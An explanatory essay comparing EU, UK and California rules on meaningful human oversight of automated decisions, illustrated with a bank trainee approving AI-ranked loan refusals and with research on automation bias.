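The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether an individual is creditworthy. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the person or body that uses it "under its authority". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that definition, under which the bank, not the employee who signs, is the deployer.

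The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since doctors trained in AI still followed planted errors. The provider is also poorly placed to do more. It can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether the reviewer gets 40 files a day or 200. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers.

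Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work.

The deployer's main duty under Article 26(2) is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements are close to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The Act doesn't define "necessary", but it would be hard to argue that someone who doesn't understand lending has the competence to oversee a lending system.

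Time could count as part of "support", although the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record when a reviewer opened and approved each file, an inspector could see a 1.2-second review like those reported at Cigna.

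Banks can fulfil a separate duty, to monitor how the system is working, by following the existing rules on their internal governance, but this doesn't cover the choice of reviewer. A deployer that breaks its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

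These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A bank may have even longer. If its lending system is in use before the December 2027 date, the high-risk rules will apply only once somebody significantly changes the system's design. So two banks could run similar systems in 2028, and only the one that started using its system later might have to appoint a competent reviewer. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

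The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems. Employers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

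An employer could probably meet the new duty by providing a suitable course, even if some staff learned little from it. But the wording of the competence requirement for high-risk systems in Article 26(2) has not changed, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The bank will therefore need a competent reviewer for its lending system, but it does not have to make every employee competent with AI.

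### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

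Because of the word "solely", Article 22 doesn't apply if a human being takes the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a signature to a decision that software has in effect made. European data protection authorities foresaw this and wrote, in guidelines they finalised in 2018, that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

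In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to an earlier stage of the process. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's decision counted, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

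In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judgment goes by real rather than formal authority. But the judgment doesn't settle how much reliance counts as "strong". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score seems to meet the test, while one that refuses 60% of them after looking at their income and savings might not. The case also concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less certain how far the same reasoning applies to a score that a bank calculates for itself.

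The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends a similar approach as good practice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a "presumption of automation by default". Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and design oversight accordingly. One of the paper's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on each suspect but often followed the tool.

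Courts have also examined whether a claimed human review was real. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

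Although that ruling came from a lawsuit by drivers rather than a regulator's inspection, it shows what an organisation may have to prove. The court asked what the reviewers knew, and a list of named approvals would not have answered that. The Cigna ruling had a similar result on a different legal basis, because the judge was interpreting the promises in a health plan.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

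The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision through *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

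The Act doesn't list the skills or powers that make human involvement meaningful, although ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful. Quickly approving a refusal based on a score probably wouldn't count, but the consequences are milder than in the EU. UK organisations may generally let a machine alone make significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

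This removes some of the incentive for nominal sign-off. A British bank that wants to automate loan refusals can often do so openly and put its experienced staff on the cases that applicants contest. But if an applicant doesn't contest a refusal, a person may never look at the file.

### California's two tests

California's privacy agency has written a more exact definition for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about consumers. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists financial and lending services among those decisions, along with housing, education, employment and healthcare. A decision has human involvement only if the reviewer:

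- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. From January 2027, a business making such decisions must notify people beforehand, tell them on request how it used the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect relatively "high-up" staff to do the reviewing. That seems likely, since junior employees often lack the authority to change a decision.

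However, the rule requires only knowledge of the *output*. Someone could know that a risk score of 80 means a high chance of default, and how the bank uses that score, without being able to tell whether the score is plausible for a particular family. The EU's phrase "necessary competence" is vaguer, but it can more easily include knowledge of lending.

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed a separate law on dismissals, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use an output that the person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that the employer can't corroborate.

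The reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but may also rely on the data behind the output, which makes the safeguard weaker than it looks. Suppose a warehouse system gives a worker a low productivity score because his scanner failed to record a third of the parcels he packed. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner data will find that they match. She would discover the fault only by asking the worker or counting parcels.

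An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this. Under that version, described in a California Legislature analysis, the reviewer had to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system to help make such a decision. The final law drops that requirement. It is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

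SB 947 is stronger on proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must demonstrate either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so the first defence may become common. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, or $50,000 for 100 unlawful dismissals if each counts as one violation. Employers may worry more about punitive damages and legal fees.

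The next table compares what the rules require. The GDPR row includes the regulators' guidelines.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority to depart | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Necessary competence and training | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Required | Deployer keeps logs for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | Required | Organisation must be able to show that it complies |
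| UK's 2025 Act | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Organisation must be able to show that it complies |
| California, consumer decisions | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Required | Depends on the business's records of the review |
| California, SB 947 | Not listed | The system's data or other supporting information | Employer can't use an output that the reviewer rejects | Employer must prove compliance once the system's use is shown |

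### A trainee with 200 refusals a day

Suppose the bank gives a trainee 200 refusals of personal loans to approve each day. An AI system has ranked the applicants by risk and proposed refusing the riskiest. The trainee has 2.4 minutes for each file, reads the score and a short summary, and almost never changes anything. If 5% of the refusals are wrong and she catches one in five of those, eight people a day receive a wrong refusal that she approved.

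| Rule | Is her approval enough? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Probably not, because she lacks the necessary competence | The bank breaches its duty, even if most of the refusals are right |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because the ranking determines the result | The bank needs a legal exception and must offer the safeguards that go with it |
| UK's 2025 Act | Probably not, for the same reason | The bank may continue, but must inform applicants and let them contest the refusal |
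| California, consumer decisions | Probably not, because she doesn't analyse other relevant information | The bank must meet the rules on notice, access and opting out, unless an exemption applies |
| California, SB 947 | The law doesn't apply to loans | None |

California's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. This exemption probably covers most of the data in an ordinary consumer loan. Although lending is on the agency's list of significant decisions, many bank customers therefore won't benefit from its inclusion.

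The choice of personal loans also matters because the AI Act's lending category and the data protection laws protect individuals. They would largely not cover a refusal to a bakery that trades as a limited company, though a baker who trades under her own name would have a better claim.

Some of the answers would change if an experienced loan officer, also with 200 files, replaced the trainee. The officer would have the competence that the AI Act requires, so the dispute would be over whether 2.4 minutes per file amounts to the necessary support. The answer under California's rule would probably stay the same, because that rule requires actual analysis, not just the ability to do it.

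If the trainee instead had ten files a day, training on the system and real freedom to approve a loan, she might well satisfy California's definition. She would still have trouble under the AI Act if she couldn't judge whether an applicant was able to repay. So a bank could pass the AI Act's test with a hurried expert and California's with an unhurried beginner, and neither would be good at catching errors.

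### Whether reviewers correct the system

All these rules assume that a suitable person will often notice when the system is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher in algorithms and public policy, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require their involvement to be meaningful. He concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require.

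Green's second objection is that such policies can do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and then lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the person overseeing it. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law puts the person in that position.

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, supports his first objection. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues gave about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on whom to hire or lend to. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one that the researchers had programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

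With the fair system, participants' choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment involved no real applicants, but the participants did this kind of work for a living, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one from students.

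Discrimination is also especially hard to catch one file at a time. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good finances apply for loans, and the system refuses 20% of the men and 30% of the women. The trainee's 200 daily refusals will then include about 120 women and 80 men. She would see the same numbers if the system treated everyone equally and 60% of the applicants were women. Even an expert who saw only the refusals couldn't tell which was happening, but someone with the figures for all applicants easily could.

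Green therefore proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the case. At the bank, providing that evidence would mean testing the trainee on files with known errors before counting her approval as a safeguard.

Regulators could apply the same idea to existing laws. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical tests of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the trainee has a certificate and an override button, but only an empirical test would show that she catches one wrong refusal in five. A reasonable compromise would be to use checklists widely and reserve the expensive tests for systems that affect the most people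 or do the most serious harm.

A good reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A person who has lost a loan or a job may want to explain something that wasn't in the file. An applicant might say that her missed payments date from a month in hospital, and someone has to be able to listen, judge whether that matters and change the result. A person who can give reasons and answer for them is also easier to hold to account than a score.

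This is a strong argument for human review when somebody contests a decision, but a much weaker one for the trainee's 200 approvals, because she never hears from the applicants. It also depends on people contesting decisions, which few of the insurers' patients did. Naming the trainee also does not hold the managers who set her workload to account.

The EDPS paper has practical suggestions for both kinds of review. The system should identify cases it isn't equipped to handle, such as an application with conflicting income records, and pass them to a person. It should show how confident it is and explain its output clearly. The organisation should train reviewers, allocate roles clearly and design the screen to encourage critical thinking. But confidence scores are only useful if they are accurate, and explanations can mislead beginners, as the experiment with skin conditions found.

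Reviewers also need to feel free to disagree, and both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues warn that fear of the consequences can stop them. A bank could reduce that fear by judging overrides on the evidence available at the time. It would also have to give its reviewers actual power. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.
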